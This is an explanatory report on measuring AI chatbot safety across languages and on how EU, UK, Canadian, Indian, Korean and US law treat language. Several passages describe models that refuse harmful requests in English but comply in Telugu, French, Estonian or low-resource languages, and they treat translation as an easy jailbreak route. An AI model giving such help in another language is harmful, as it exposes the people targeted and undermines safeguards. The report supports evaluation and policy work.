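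An error like this can completely hide a gap between languages. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of requests in English and 20% in Japanese. If the judge catches every unsafe answer in English but only half of them in Japanese, the measured rate will be 10% in both languages.

Judges most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. In another case, both models refused an English request about using a brand's spokesperson in a fake advertisement without permission. When asked in Telugu, one gave step-by-step instructions, and the judge accepted them because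 they ended with a short discussion of ethics.

Human grading is also imperfect. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds about the same answer. One native speaker graded all the Telugu answers, so part of the 15.0% may reflect that person's views. In the joint test, graders could see the automated verdict before giving their own. This probably made them agree with it more often, so the true disagreement may be larger.

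Other judges have performed better. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 answers and found that GPT-5.2 agreed with two human graders on whether an answer was safe in 93.2% to 96.6% of cases. But the sample had only 30 answers per language, and for most of the languages the graders relied on Google Translate. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking a judge separately in each language before relying on it. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up by the same network of institutes, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) in nine languages. The follow-up used two judges instead of one, though one of them supports only English, according to its developer.

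### What translated tests miss

Most multilingual tests begin in English, and a translation can change how dangerous a request is. In the prompts Zhang and colleagues used, a request for how to "hot-wire a car" had become one for how to "warm a car". The test may then count a helpful answer about warming a car as a safety failure. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 11% of them, although the set was supposed to contain careful human translations. Translation quality had only a weak effect on the overall results, so mistranslation doesn't explain the gaps between languages, but it did account for some of the most extreme individual results.

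In the joint test, the English version of one prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version asked it only to "copy" the handwriting, which sounds innocent. Errors can also accumulate over successive translations. The translators worked from an English version of a Japanese original for some of the Telugu prompts, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu.

An accurate translation can still test the wrong thing. One Cantonese prompt dealt with copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the graders were applying Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was legal. A translated test may also leave out important topics, such as tuberculosis in a health test or caste in a test for stereotypes. The Indian experts chose caste as one of their main concerns before the first Singapore exercise.

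Poor language skills also complicate safety tests. One of the models in the joint test answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English, and graders marked many other answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The Canadian team that graded Telugu thought the models should often have said that they did not understand the language, but the models hardly ever did. To address this problem, the later test of agents also recorded whether the output was in the right language, made sense and was free of invented details.

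A limit on answer length can make a chatbot seem safer in one language than in another. *IndicSafe*, the test for South Asian languages, cut off every answer after 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Models tend to split words into more fragments in languages that are rare in their training data, so the limit can allow much shorter answers in those languages and may cut them off before they reach anything harmful.

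### What is known about the leading models

Most of these studies used small, old or open models, partly because researchers can examine and run them more cheaply, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use in late 2026. When Azime and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it handled risk almost as well in African languages as in English. This suggests a newer model can have a much smaller gap than Gemini 2.5 Flash had in Faruna's test. But the two tests used different requests and grading methods, so they do not show how quickly the gap is closing.

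Developers have far more data about their own models and publish some of it in system cards, the reports released with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. Overall rates like these, though good, reveal little about a model's safety in any one language. If 90% of a test's prompts were in English, a model that passed all of them could fail half of the rest and still score 95%.

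A useful test result would also have to specify which product was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If those protections worked less well in Amharic than in English, a test of the model without them would not reveal the difference. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether safety failures outside English come mainly from the models, the filters around them or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

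## The EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026: what it asks about language

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for the products companies build on them. It does not require either to be equally safe in every language, and almost every mention of language in it concerns paperwork. For high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, its rules on data and testing still support a good argument that a company must test each language in which it sells the system. The argument is much weaker for general chatbots, except for serious misuse, such as help with weapons, or certain sexual images.

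### Documents that somebody must be able to read

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or sells one under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Most of the language rules ensure that deployers or authorities can read what the provider has written.

| Provision | Document | Language required |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 and recital 72 | Instructions for use | One that deployers easily understand, as the member state determines |
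| Articles 21 and 23 | Proof from a provider or importer that a system meets the rules | One that the authority easily understands |
| Articles 22 and 54 | The mandate of a foreign provider's representative in the EU | An official EU language |
| Article 44 | Certificates from outside assessors | One that authorities in the assessor's country easily understand |
| Article 47 | The provider's declaration that a system meets the rules | One that authorities in each country of sale easily understand |
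| Article 77 | Records for bodies that protect fundamental rights | "Accessible language" |

The rule on the language of instructions is partly an inference. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 13 only requires instructions to be "comprehensible to deployers". The sentence about language is in the preamble, which another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, reproduces. A preamble guides interpretation but does not create duties. Finland could still rely on it to insist on instructions in both Finnish and Swedish. In Article 77, "accessible language" may simply mean plain wording.

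The EU uses similar wording for other products. A text at EU Monitor on electrical equipment requires manufacturers to give authorities documents "in a language which can be easily understood by that authority". This is enough for a toaster, which works the same way whatever language its manual is in, but an AI system can misread Estonian even if its Estonian manual is perfect.

None of these rules directly helps a job applicant or a chatbot user. Article 50 requires companies to tell people clearly that they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't specify a language, but an English notice would hardly be clear to someone who reads only Estonian. The preamble names language once as a personal trait, in a list of categories that a biometric system might sort people into.

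### Data from the setting where people will use the system

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, border control and access to essential public services. The second is mainly AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Article 10(4) is the best basis for requiring a high-risk system to work in a particular language. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces, the data a provider uses to train and test the system must take into account whatever is "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is intended to be used. The language people write in is surely part of that setting. If most job applications in Tallinn are in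 Estonian, data containing only English applications doesn't reflect how employers there will use the system.

A provider could argue that lawmakers chose not to mention language, because the list omits the word "linguistic", which the EU had used two years earlier in the Digital Services Act's rule on risk assessment. This argument has some force, but the four adjectives in the list are broad, and it is hard to describe the context of a system that reads text without mentioning the text's language.

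Article 10 also requires data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights. They may use a combination of data sets to meet the data standards, so a separate Estonian set can make up for a main set that is mostly Finnish. But Article 10 does not require the two sets to be the same size, so a provider with two million Finnish applications and 20,000 Estonian ones might comply.

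Article 42(1) makes it easier to show compliance with Article 10(4) by creating a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must start by assuming that the provider has met the duty. According to the reference page *Article 42*, the presumption covers systems "trained and tested on data reflecting" the setting of intended use. The rule is nearly circular, because the condition for the presumption is almost the same as the duty itself. But it covers testing as well as training, so a provider that trained its system on Estonian and tested it only on Finnish should not get the presumption for Estonian. The presumption does not affect the separate duties on bias and accuracy.

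### Risk and accuracy

Article 9 requires providers to identify the risks a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them to an acceptable level. They must also test the system before selling it to ensure that it performs "consistently" for its intended purpose. If that purpose includes reading three languages, a system that works in only two arguably fails this requirement.

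The provider has considerable freedom in how it tests. It must choose measures and pass marks in advance that suit the purpose, but Article 9 does not require a separate pass mark for each language. How the provider describes a risk also matters, because the remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. A provider that lists "wrongly rejecting qualified Estonian speakers" as a hazard must reduce that risk to an acceptable level, whereas listing only "wrongly rejecting qualified applicants" lets good results in Finnish compensate for bad ones in Estonian.

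Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", which means over time. A system that is equally poor in Estonian every year would meet the consistency requirement, though its accuracy might still not be appropriate. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, treats the meaning of appropriate accuracy as an open question, which it attributes to the wide range of systems and uses that the Act covers. The Act leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to be developed later and requires the Commission to encourage that work.

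The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate". This could become a duty to disclose accuracy by language, but a provider that prefers to publish one overall figure would argue that a breakdown is not appropriate in its case.

### "To the extent required by the intended purpose"

Article 10(4) applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". The Commission's summary of the article omits these words, which makes the duty look stricter than it is, though the Commission warns that its summaries have no legal force.

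The qualification should not usually prevent the duty from applying to a product that works with text. A tool cannot rank Estonian applications properly unless it handles Estonian well, so its purpose requires Estonian data. In some cases, the qualification limits the duty sensibly. The language spoken in a factory hardly matters to a camera system that checks whether workers are wearing helmets, and Article 10(4) would not require the provider to consider it.

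The provider defines the tool's intended purpose, so it could declare that the tool is for Finnish and Swedish only, and Article 10(4) would then require no Estonian data. However, the Act's definition of intended purpose also includes the provider's advertising and sales materials. A company could not easily advertise the tool to employers in Tallinn as fluent in Estonian while excluding Estonian in the instructions. The definition covers two of the ways a provider can serve a language, by offering the product in that language or by advertising support for it.

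The provider's duties are less clear when it merely knows that people use another language. Suppose the instructions exclude Estonian, but employers keep uploading Estonian applications and the system keeps ranking them. The Act would probably class this as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the resulting risks. But it ties the duty to address risks to the system's intended use, so the provider could argue that it did not have to improve the Estonian results. The instructions would still have to describe any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

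A warning may be the right response if the provider really does not serve Estonian, but it would be a poor one if the provider earned much of its income from employers who ignored it.

### A recruitment tool in Finnish, Swedish and Estonian

Suppose a company sells employers in Finland and Estonia software that ranks job applications, and advertises it in Finnish, Swedish and Estonian. In tests, the software rejects 10% of qualified applicants who write in Finnish, 12% of those writing in Swedish and 25% of those writing in Estonian. If 80% of qualified applicants write in Finnish, 5% in Swedish and 15% in Estonian, it rejects about 12% of qualified applicants overall. An employer who saw only the overall figure would not know that the software rejects qualified applicants who write in Estonian two and a half times as often as those who write in Finnish.

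The company advertises all three languages, so each is part of the intended purpose and needs suitable data. Testing only in Finnish would be hard to defend. The reference to a geographical setting may matter for Swedish. Applications from Sweden contain few Finnish schools, qualifications and employers, so a tool trained only on those applications might undervalue a Swedish speaker from Helsinki.

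But the company would not have to bring the Estonian error rate down to 10%. It might set a maximum of 30% for every language, declare the remaining risk acceptable and publish the results. An authority could object that a recruitment tool lacks an appropriate level of accuracy if it rejects a quarter of qualified applicants. That objection would apply even if the Finnish rate were also 25%, so it concerns a minimum standard rather than parity between languages.

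The case for treating the gap as discrimination is stronger when speakers of different languages compete for the same jobs. If Finnish and Estonian speakers both apply for a job in Helsinki, the tool gives the Finnish speakers an advantage. If every applicant for a job in Tallinn writes in Estonian, the tool makes more mistakes than it does in Finnish, but it does not favour any applicant because of their language.

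To look for the problem, the company could have people rewrite each of 500 applications in all three languages, then compare the scores. The Act allows providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, but the company would probably not need such data because it could use invented applicants. The test would have the usual weakness of translated material, since an Estonian speaker may present the same career differently from a Finnish speaker.

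No outside assessor would normally check the results. Among Annex III systems, the amended Act lets outside assessors examine only biometric ones, so the recruitment company would assess its own compliance. An authority could ask for the company's records later.

Employers must also monitor the tool and assign people competent to oversee it, which should rule out leaving Estonian applications to a manager who cannot read them. Before using the tool, a city council would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how it would handle complaints. A private employer generally would not have to do this unless it provided public services.

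### What the Charter adds

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit about language than the AI Act. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language, and Article 22 requires the Union to respect linguistic diversity. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so an Estonian speaker who gets worse answers from a private chatbot cannot simply sue the company under Article 22.

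Article 21 can sometimes apply between private parties. In *Egenberger* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a job applicant to rely on it against a church organisation that had required applicants to belong to a church. But an EU directive already prohibited religious discrimination at work, and no equivalent directive covers language. The rejected applicants might instead argue that the tool puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, which EU law prohibits in employment. They would have to show that language and ethnic origin were closely enough linked in their case, and the employer could try to justify its use of the tool.

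Workers might also be able to rely on the EU rules on free movement. In *Angonese* (2000), a private bank in the Italian city of Bolzano accepted only one local certificate as proof that applicants were bilingual. The Court held that EU law barred this requirement because people from other countries had little chance of getting the certificate. An Estonian worker could make a similar argument about a tool that screened applications for jobs in Finland. The argument would not help someone whose case had no link to another member state.

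The Charter probably has more effect through the AI Act itself. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider risks to fundamental rights, so a provider that knows its tool treats Estonian speakers worse should include that in its assessment. Authorities must interpret the Act in line with the Charter, which also supports the argument that a "contextual" setting includes language. Article 77 lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain the records they need from the authority that supervises the tool. Article 9 still does not require equal results, but together these provisions make it harder for a provider to treat poor performance in Estonian as only a quality problem.

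### Why a general chatbot has fewer duties

Suppose another company offers a general chatbot in the same three languages and advertises it for help with writing, travel and everyday questions. This is not a high-risk use, so Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not apply. If the chatbot gives sound advice on chest pain in Finnish but dangerous advice in Estonian, the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not require the company to find or fix the difference.

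That would change if an employer turned the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The employer would then be responsible for the data and the tests, although it might know little about how the model learned Estonian. The original company must normally provide information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

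The amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also let companies outside the high-risk category use sensitive personal data to look for bias, under the same strict conditions. A chatbot company may therefore check whether its product treats ethnic groups differently, but the amendment "does not create any obligation" to do so.

The lack of general safety duties for chatbots matters less if a product is also subject to the Digital Services Act. For AI systems that are part of a designated platform or search engine, the amendment's preamble makes the Digital Services Act risk assessment the starting point for supervision. A chatbot company without such a designation does not have to consider "linguistic aspects".

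### The most capable models

The AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models. These duties apply to the model, not the finished chatbot. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate such a model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level".

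Article 55 does not mention language, and the definition of systemic risk leaves out many of the harms that users of smaller languages need protection from. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and to have a significant impact on the EU market. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon meets this description. A model that misunderstands a suicidal person writing in Estonian probably doesn't, because the danger comes from a weakness in the model rather than a high-impact capability.

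The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how providers can meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk. Neither the measures on evaluation, mitigation and reporting (3.2 to 7.3) nor the four appendices expressly require tests in several languages. Signing the Code is voluntary and can help a provider show that it complies, but according to the amendment's preamble, signing does not create a presumption of conformity.

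Two provisions still support an argument for multilingual testing. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. Translating a request takes seconds and no technical skill, so a test without translated requests omits a method that even an amateur attacker could use. Aziz, Hanif and Koto found that small open models refused harmful requests only about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, so a provider that tested only in English would not know how well its safeguards handled requests in Khmer.

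Measure 5.1 supports this argument better than Appendix 3.2 does. Evaluators can find out what a model is capable of by removing its refusals and questioning it in the language it handles best, often English. If the model cannot explain how to make a dangerous virus in English, it is unlikely to do so in Khmer. An English test can therefore be a reasonable guide to the greatest danger, but it provides little evidence of whether the refusals and filters work in Khmer.

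Manipulation, one of the risks the Code names, is different because it has to be done in the victims' language. Someone who wants to influence an election in Slovakia needs to persuade people in Slovak. Testing a model's ability to manipulate people in English, even with its refusals removed, would not show how well it could do so in Slovak.

Providers can reply that the Code requires safeguards to be appropriate and efforts to be proportionate to the risk, which leaves the choice of languages largely to them. If a model writes Igala so badly that its instructions for a weapon would be useless, a full test in Igala would add little. A provider could also use a filter that translates every request into English before checking it, and argue that extensive tests of the filter in English were enough. That argument would be reasonable only if the provider had also tested the translation.

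This reply justifies testing some languages less than others, but it does not justify testing only English. The developer knows which languages its model handles well, and a successful attack is most dangerous in those languages. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing for attacks in a wide range of languages, which also weakens any claim that English-only testing is the state of the art. A provider that tested 15 languages and published its reasons for leaving out the rest would have a much better case than one that tested only English.

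Even full compliance with the Code would not guarantee that AI products are equally safe in every language. It would protect Estonians from a weapon that somebody designed with a chatbot's help, in whatever language, but it would not ensure that an Estonian speaker who asked about chest pain received advice as safe as the advice in English.

### The new bans on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5, as amended that year, has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This prohibition applies directly to general chatbots, and it may be the Act's strongest argument for safeguards that work in several languages.

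The ban covers systems designed to produce such material. It also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the system from producing the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse the provider observes or learns of from reports. The amendment's preamble lists refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and both can fail in some languages.

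An image generator might refuse an English request to undress a woman in a photograph but carry out the same request in Estonian. Suppose the result is reproducible and the user has not modified anything. The provider could say it had not expected the failure, but that would be a weak defence because researchers have published similar failures since 2023. Once a user reported the problem, the provider would have to correct it.

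The ban still leaves some room for argument about what is reasonable for a particular system. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Failure rates of one in a million in English and three in a million in Estonian might therefore be acceptable. The rule sets a minimum standard for every language the system responds in, including those the provider never advertised, but it does not require equal protection above that minimum. It also covers only these images and similar material, so it would not help a user who received dangerous medical advice.

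The penalties are also the highest in the Act. They can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### When the duties apply

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the delay does not cover the transparency duties in Article 50.

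| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

As a result, nobody in the EU has to comply with Articles 9, 10 and 15 yet, and no authority has had to decide whether Article 10(4) covers language. The delay gives the Commission and the standards bodies time to settle this. A technical standard that required separate test results for each advertised language would remove much of the uncertainty, and the Commission could recommend such testing in its guidelines on Articles 8 to 15.

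The Commission can already act through its AI Office against providers of general-purpose models. The amendment also made the Office the main supervisor of most chatbots built by the developer of the underlying model. The Office can demand access to these chatbots and appoint outside experts, so it has the legal power to have one tested in Estonian, for example, though it may not have the staff to do so.

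Some recruitment tools will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027, because the Act exempts systems already on the market before that date unless the provider significantly changes their design. Suppose the recruitment company launches its tool in Finnish and Swedish in 2026 and adds Estonian in 2028. If it retrains the model for Estonian, an authority could well call that a significant change, and the whole tool would have to comply. If it only translates the menus and uses the existing model to process Estonian applications, it could argue that the design had not changed. The company could then keep the exemption by choosing the approach that is more likely to serve Estonian speakers badly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but the exemption has no end date for private employers.

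## National laws up to 2026: where language enters

National laws mostly treat language and online safety as separate subjects. Language laws set which languages a government or business must use, while safety laws seldom mention language. The UK's rules for social media do mention it, as does a US rule on translation in health care. But some Canadian language laws, which predate chatbots, require more equality between languages than any of the safety laws do.

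### The United Kingdom: moderators for the languages people use

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search companies to reduce illegal content and to remove it when it appears. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice on how to comply. A company that follows them counts as complying, and one that uses its own method must show that it meets the Act's duties.

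Under measure ICU C6 of Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, companies should give their moderation teams enough resources to carry out the company's policies and meet its targets, "having regard to" UK users' language needs, as identified in the company's risk assessment. The measure covers services with more than 7 million monthly UK users, and smaller services with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm. Ofcom issued the codes in February 2025.

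This is a process duty, and it covers more languages than the staffing reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. It could apply to Urdu or Tigrinya as well as to English. If fighting in Tigray led to threats among Tigrinya speakers in London, a platform would have two reasons to respond, because ICU C6 also calls for companies to prepare for outside events that increase the need for moderation. But the measure doesn't require companies to publish how many moderators they have for each language, so outsiders would struggle to check compliance.

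Ofcom's *Service design and user choice*, which gives the reasons for the measure, says that companies should be equipped to moderate a language if "a large proportion" of their UK users are likely to use it. That wording favours languages with many speakers. In the 2021 census, about 612,000 people in England and Wales, or about 1% of the population, gave Polish as their main language. Polish might not qualify on a general platform, although it would on a service for Poles in Britain.

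The required targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation are also weak, because companies choose the figures and need not set separate ones for each language. A platform that reviews mostly English posts could therefore meet a 95% accuracy target while getting a third of its Polish decisions wrong.

The Conscious Advertising Network, a campaign group, wanted Ofcom to require moderation in every language spoken in the UK. Ofcom declined to be more prescriptive "at this stage". It argued that for less common languages, a moderator who understands Britain and its definitions of illegal content might be more useful than a fluent speaker. Choosing between the two is a real difficulty for a small forum that can afford only one moderator, but the argument is less convincing for Meta, which could teach a fluent speaker the British rules.

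Some of Ofcom's evidence about existing language coverage came from the companies. Twitter, for example, told Ofcom in 2022 that its teams covered the languages the service used. The company, now called X, later dropped its moderators for several EU languages.

Ofcom's rules on complaints are less explicit about language. Companies must make their complaint forms easy to find and use, and must consider disabled people and the reading age of the youngest permitted users. They must also consider the groups they identify in their risk assessments, which could include Polish speakers, but Ofcom does not tell them to translate the forms.

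The Act's coverage of chatbots is incomplete. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), lists only search engines and services on which users share content with each other as within the Act's scope. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but one that only answers questions from its own training may fall into neither category, in which case ICU C6 would not apply to it.

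The codes are still changing. Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* would add measures on responding to crises, and Ofcom submitted further amendments to the government on 16 November 2026, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).

### Protecting a language or protecting its speakers

Ofcom's own work falls under a different kind of language law, which requires public bodies in Wales to follow official standards for the use of Welsh. In *Our work in the Welsh language* (2023), Ofcom promises to treat Welsh "no less favourably" than English. It has since set up a dedicated Welsh unit, according to its report to the Welsh Language Commissioner. A Welsh speaker can therefore write to Ofcom in Welsh about a platform that has no Welsh complaint form and may have no moderator who reads Welsh. Woodhouse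 notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints, though it can use them as evidence about a service.

The Welsh standards protect the language's status. Nearly all adult Welsh speakers also speak English, so the standards matter mainly for their right to use Welsh and for the language's survival. A newly arrived Romanian speaker in Cardiff may be much less able to understand an English warning, but has no equivalent right. Lawmakers choose which languages to protect in this way for historical and political reasons, whereas a safety law would have to consider who might be harmed because they cannot read a message or because nobody can read the messages they write.

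Quebec's 1977 Charter of the French Language mainly concerns the status of French, but section 52.1 comes close to requiring equal safety across languages. It requires software to be available in French unless no French version exists. A company may also sell the software in other languages, but the French version must be available on terms no less favourable, apart from some differences in price, and its technical characteristics must be at least equivalent.

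If a filter is a technical characteristic, a chatbot with weaker filters in French than in English might violate section 52.1. The joint test by AI safety institutes showed such a gap, with both models resisting jailbreaks less well in French than in English. Reading the section this way would make it an outcome duty, because it would require a result measured against another language.

But the argument is untested and has several weaknesses. Quebec added the section in 1997, when people bought software on disks, and a court might decide that "technical characteristics" means functions and menus, not how reliably a model refuses. A chatbot company could also say that it has one model with no separate French version. The exception would apply to a product with no French version, so the section demands more of companies that serve French speakers than of those that don't. The section protects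 only French, so a chatbot could be less safe in English or Inuktitut without violating it. Fines for a company's first offence range from 3,000 to 30,000 Canadian dollars. Each day can count as a separate offence, but even a year of fines at that maximum would total about 11 million dollars.

Canada's federal language law goes further on service quality but applies mainly to public bodies. The Official Languages Act requires federal institutions to serve the public in English and French. In *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the services must be of equal quality, and that this may require different content for the two communities. A federal agency might therefore not meet that standard by translating its English chatbot and its tests into French.

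The Act also applies to Air Canada, a private airline that the state used to own. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information, in English, about discounts for bereaved travellers. If a French version of such a chatbot made mistakes like this more often, its users could complain to the Commissioner of Official Languages that they were receiving a worse service, but they could not use the Act against OpenAI or Google.

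Canada has not extended this standard to private AI products. A federal AI bill that would have regulated high-impact systems lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

### India: rules users can read

India's rules for online platforms cover many more languages than Quebec's, but require much less in each. The Information Technology Rules of 2021, as amended in 2022, require platforms to provide their terms and privacy policies in the user's choice of English or any of the 22 Indian languages listed in the constitution. Like the Digital Services Act's rule on terms and conditions, this only requires platforms to provide documents. A platform could publish its rules in Santali, which more than seven million people speak, without employing anyone who could enforce them in that language.

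The rules include a limited duty to check automated moderation. Platforms with at least five million registered Indian users should try to use software to find certain material, such as depictions of rape or child abuse. They must periodically review that software for accuracy, fairness and any tendency towards bias and discrimination. The rules do not say that the review must compare languages, though an honest review of a text classifier surely would. These platforms must also publish monthly reports on complaints and removals, but they need not break the figures down by language.

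Platforms in India that break the rules can lose their legal immunity for what users post. This gives them a strong reason to comply, but it can also lead them to block more than the law requires. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours, instead of 36, to remove content after an order from a court or the government. A company with no Tamil reader on duty can hardly check an order about a Tamil post in that time.

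It is less clear how far these rules apply to chatbots, because the rules regulate intermediaries, which store or pass on other people's content, while a chatbot writes its own answers.

The Indian government's general approach to AI is mostly voluntary. The electronics and information technology ministry (MeitY) lists "personalized education in local languages" among AI's benefits in the foreword to its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The government's news service describes "Do No Harm" as the framework's core principle (Press Information Bureau, 2025). But *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners, notes that the guidelines rely on voluntary measures, so a company would not break the law by testing its product for harm only in English.

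India's public AI projects also treat language mainly as a matter of access. SabhaSaar, a tool that writes minutes of village meetings, works in 14 Indian languages and should produce "unbiased records", according to the Press Information Bureau. Village meetings help decide who receives public benefits, so a mistake in the minutes could keep a family from getting a house. Villagers cannot tell from the number of supported languages how often the tool makes such mistakes in their own.

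### South Korea: general duties and no list of languages

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its definition of AI includes "language comprehension" among the human abilities that AI imitates, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act does not require companies to test a system's safety in Korean or any other language.

The act sets out three groups of duties. Providers of generative AI must tell users that a product uses it and label certain output. Providers of systems above a threshold for computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. High-impact systems, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, need human oversight and plans for managing risk and protecting users. High-impact uses include the assessment of school pupils and some uses in public services, according to the *Framework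 Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from the American research centre CSET.

These are process duties, and they could cover language indirectly, as the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could. A company that sells a tool for deciding who gets a public service in Korea could hardly assess its risks properly without testing it in Korean. It would have a weaker reason to test it in Vietnamese, though many immigrants in Korea speak it. The legal argument for testing in any language is weaker under the Korean Act than under the EU Act, because the Korean Act has no equivalent requirement that data reflect the setting where people will use the system.

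The Act gives Korea some leverage over American companies, whose models are often better tested in English than in Korean. It applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and larger foreign providers with no office in Korea must appoint a representative there. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises companies to assess compliance before they launch a product in Korea. But just before the Act took effect, the science ministry promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

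### The United States: a human check on machine translation

US civil rights law treats some language barriers as discrimination based on national origin. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits such discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco's schools had violated Title VI by teaching Chinese-speaking pupils in English without helping them understand it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, applies similar protection to health care.

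The most specific rule on AI and language comes from the health department's regulations under Section 1557, which apply to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the government's online eCFR, requires them to take "reasonable steps" to give each eligible person with limited English meaningful access. Any language help they have to provide must be free, accurate and timely.

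A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. A hospital that uses a chatbot to translate instructions for taking a blood thinner into Pashto must have such a translator check the result. The rule makes no exception for languages in which translators are hard to find.

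It also sets a higher standard for the reviewer than the EU does for a content moderator. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* summarizes a letter in which HHS, the US health department, explained the duties to health providers. According to the law firm's summary, an employee's own claim to be proficient is not enough, and the human review should happen "as soon as practicable". If that allows a hospital to hand out a translation first and check it later, a patient could act on a mistake before anybody finds it.

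This is mainly a duty to follow a process, though it also sets a minimum standard by requiring language help to be accurate. It does not require a hospital to measure whether its Pashto instructions contain more errors than its English ones. It also fits translated text better than text generated directly in another language. If a hospital's chatbot writes advice directly in Spanish, a translator has no source text to compare it with. The hospital could argue that the rule on machine translation does not apply, but it would still have a general duty to provide meaningful access.

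The duty falls on the health provider, not the AI developer. The rule does not protect a Pashto speaker with chest pain who asks a consumer chatbot for advice at home, even if the local hospital uses the same model to translate documents under a translator's supervision.

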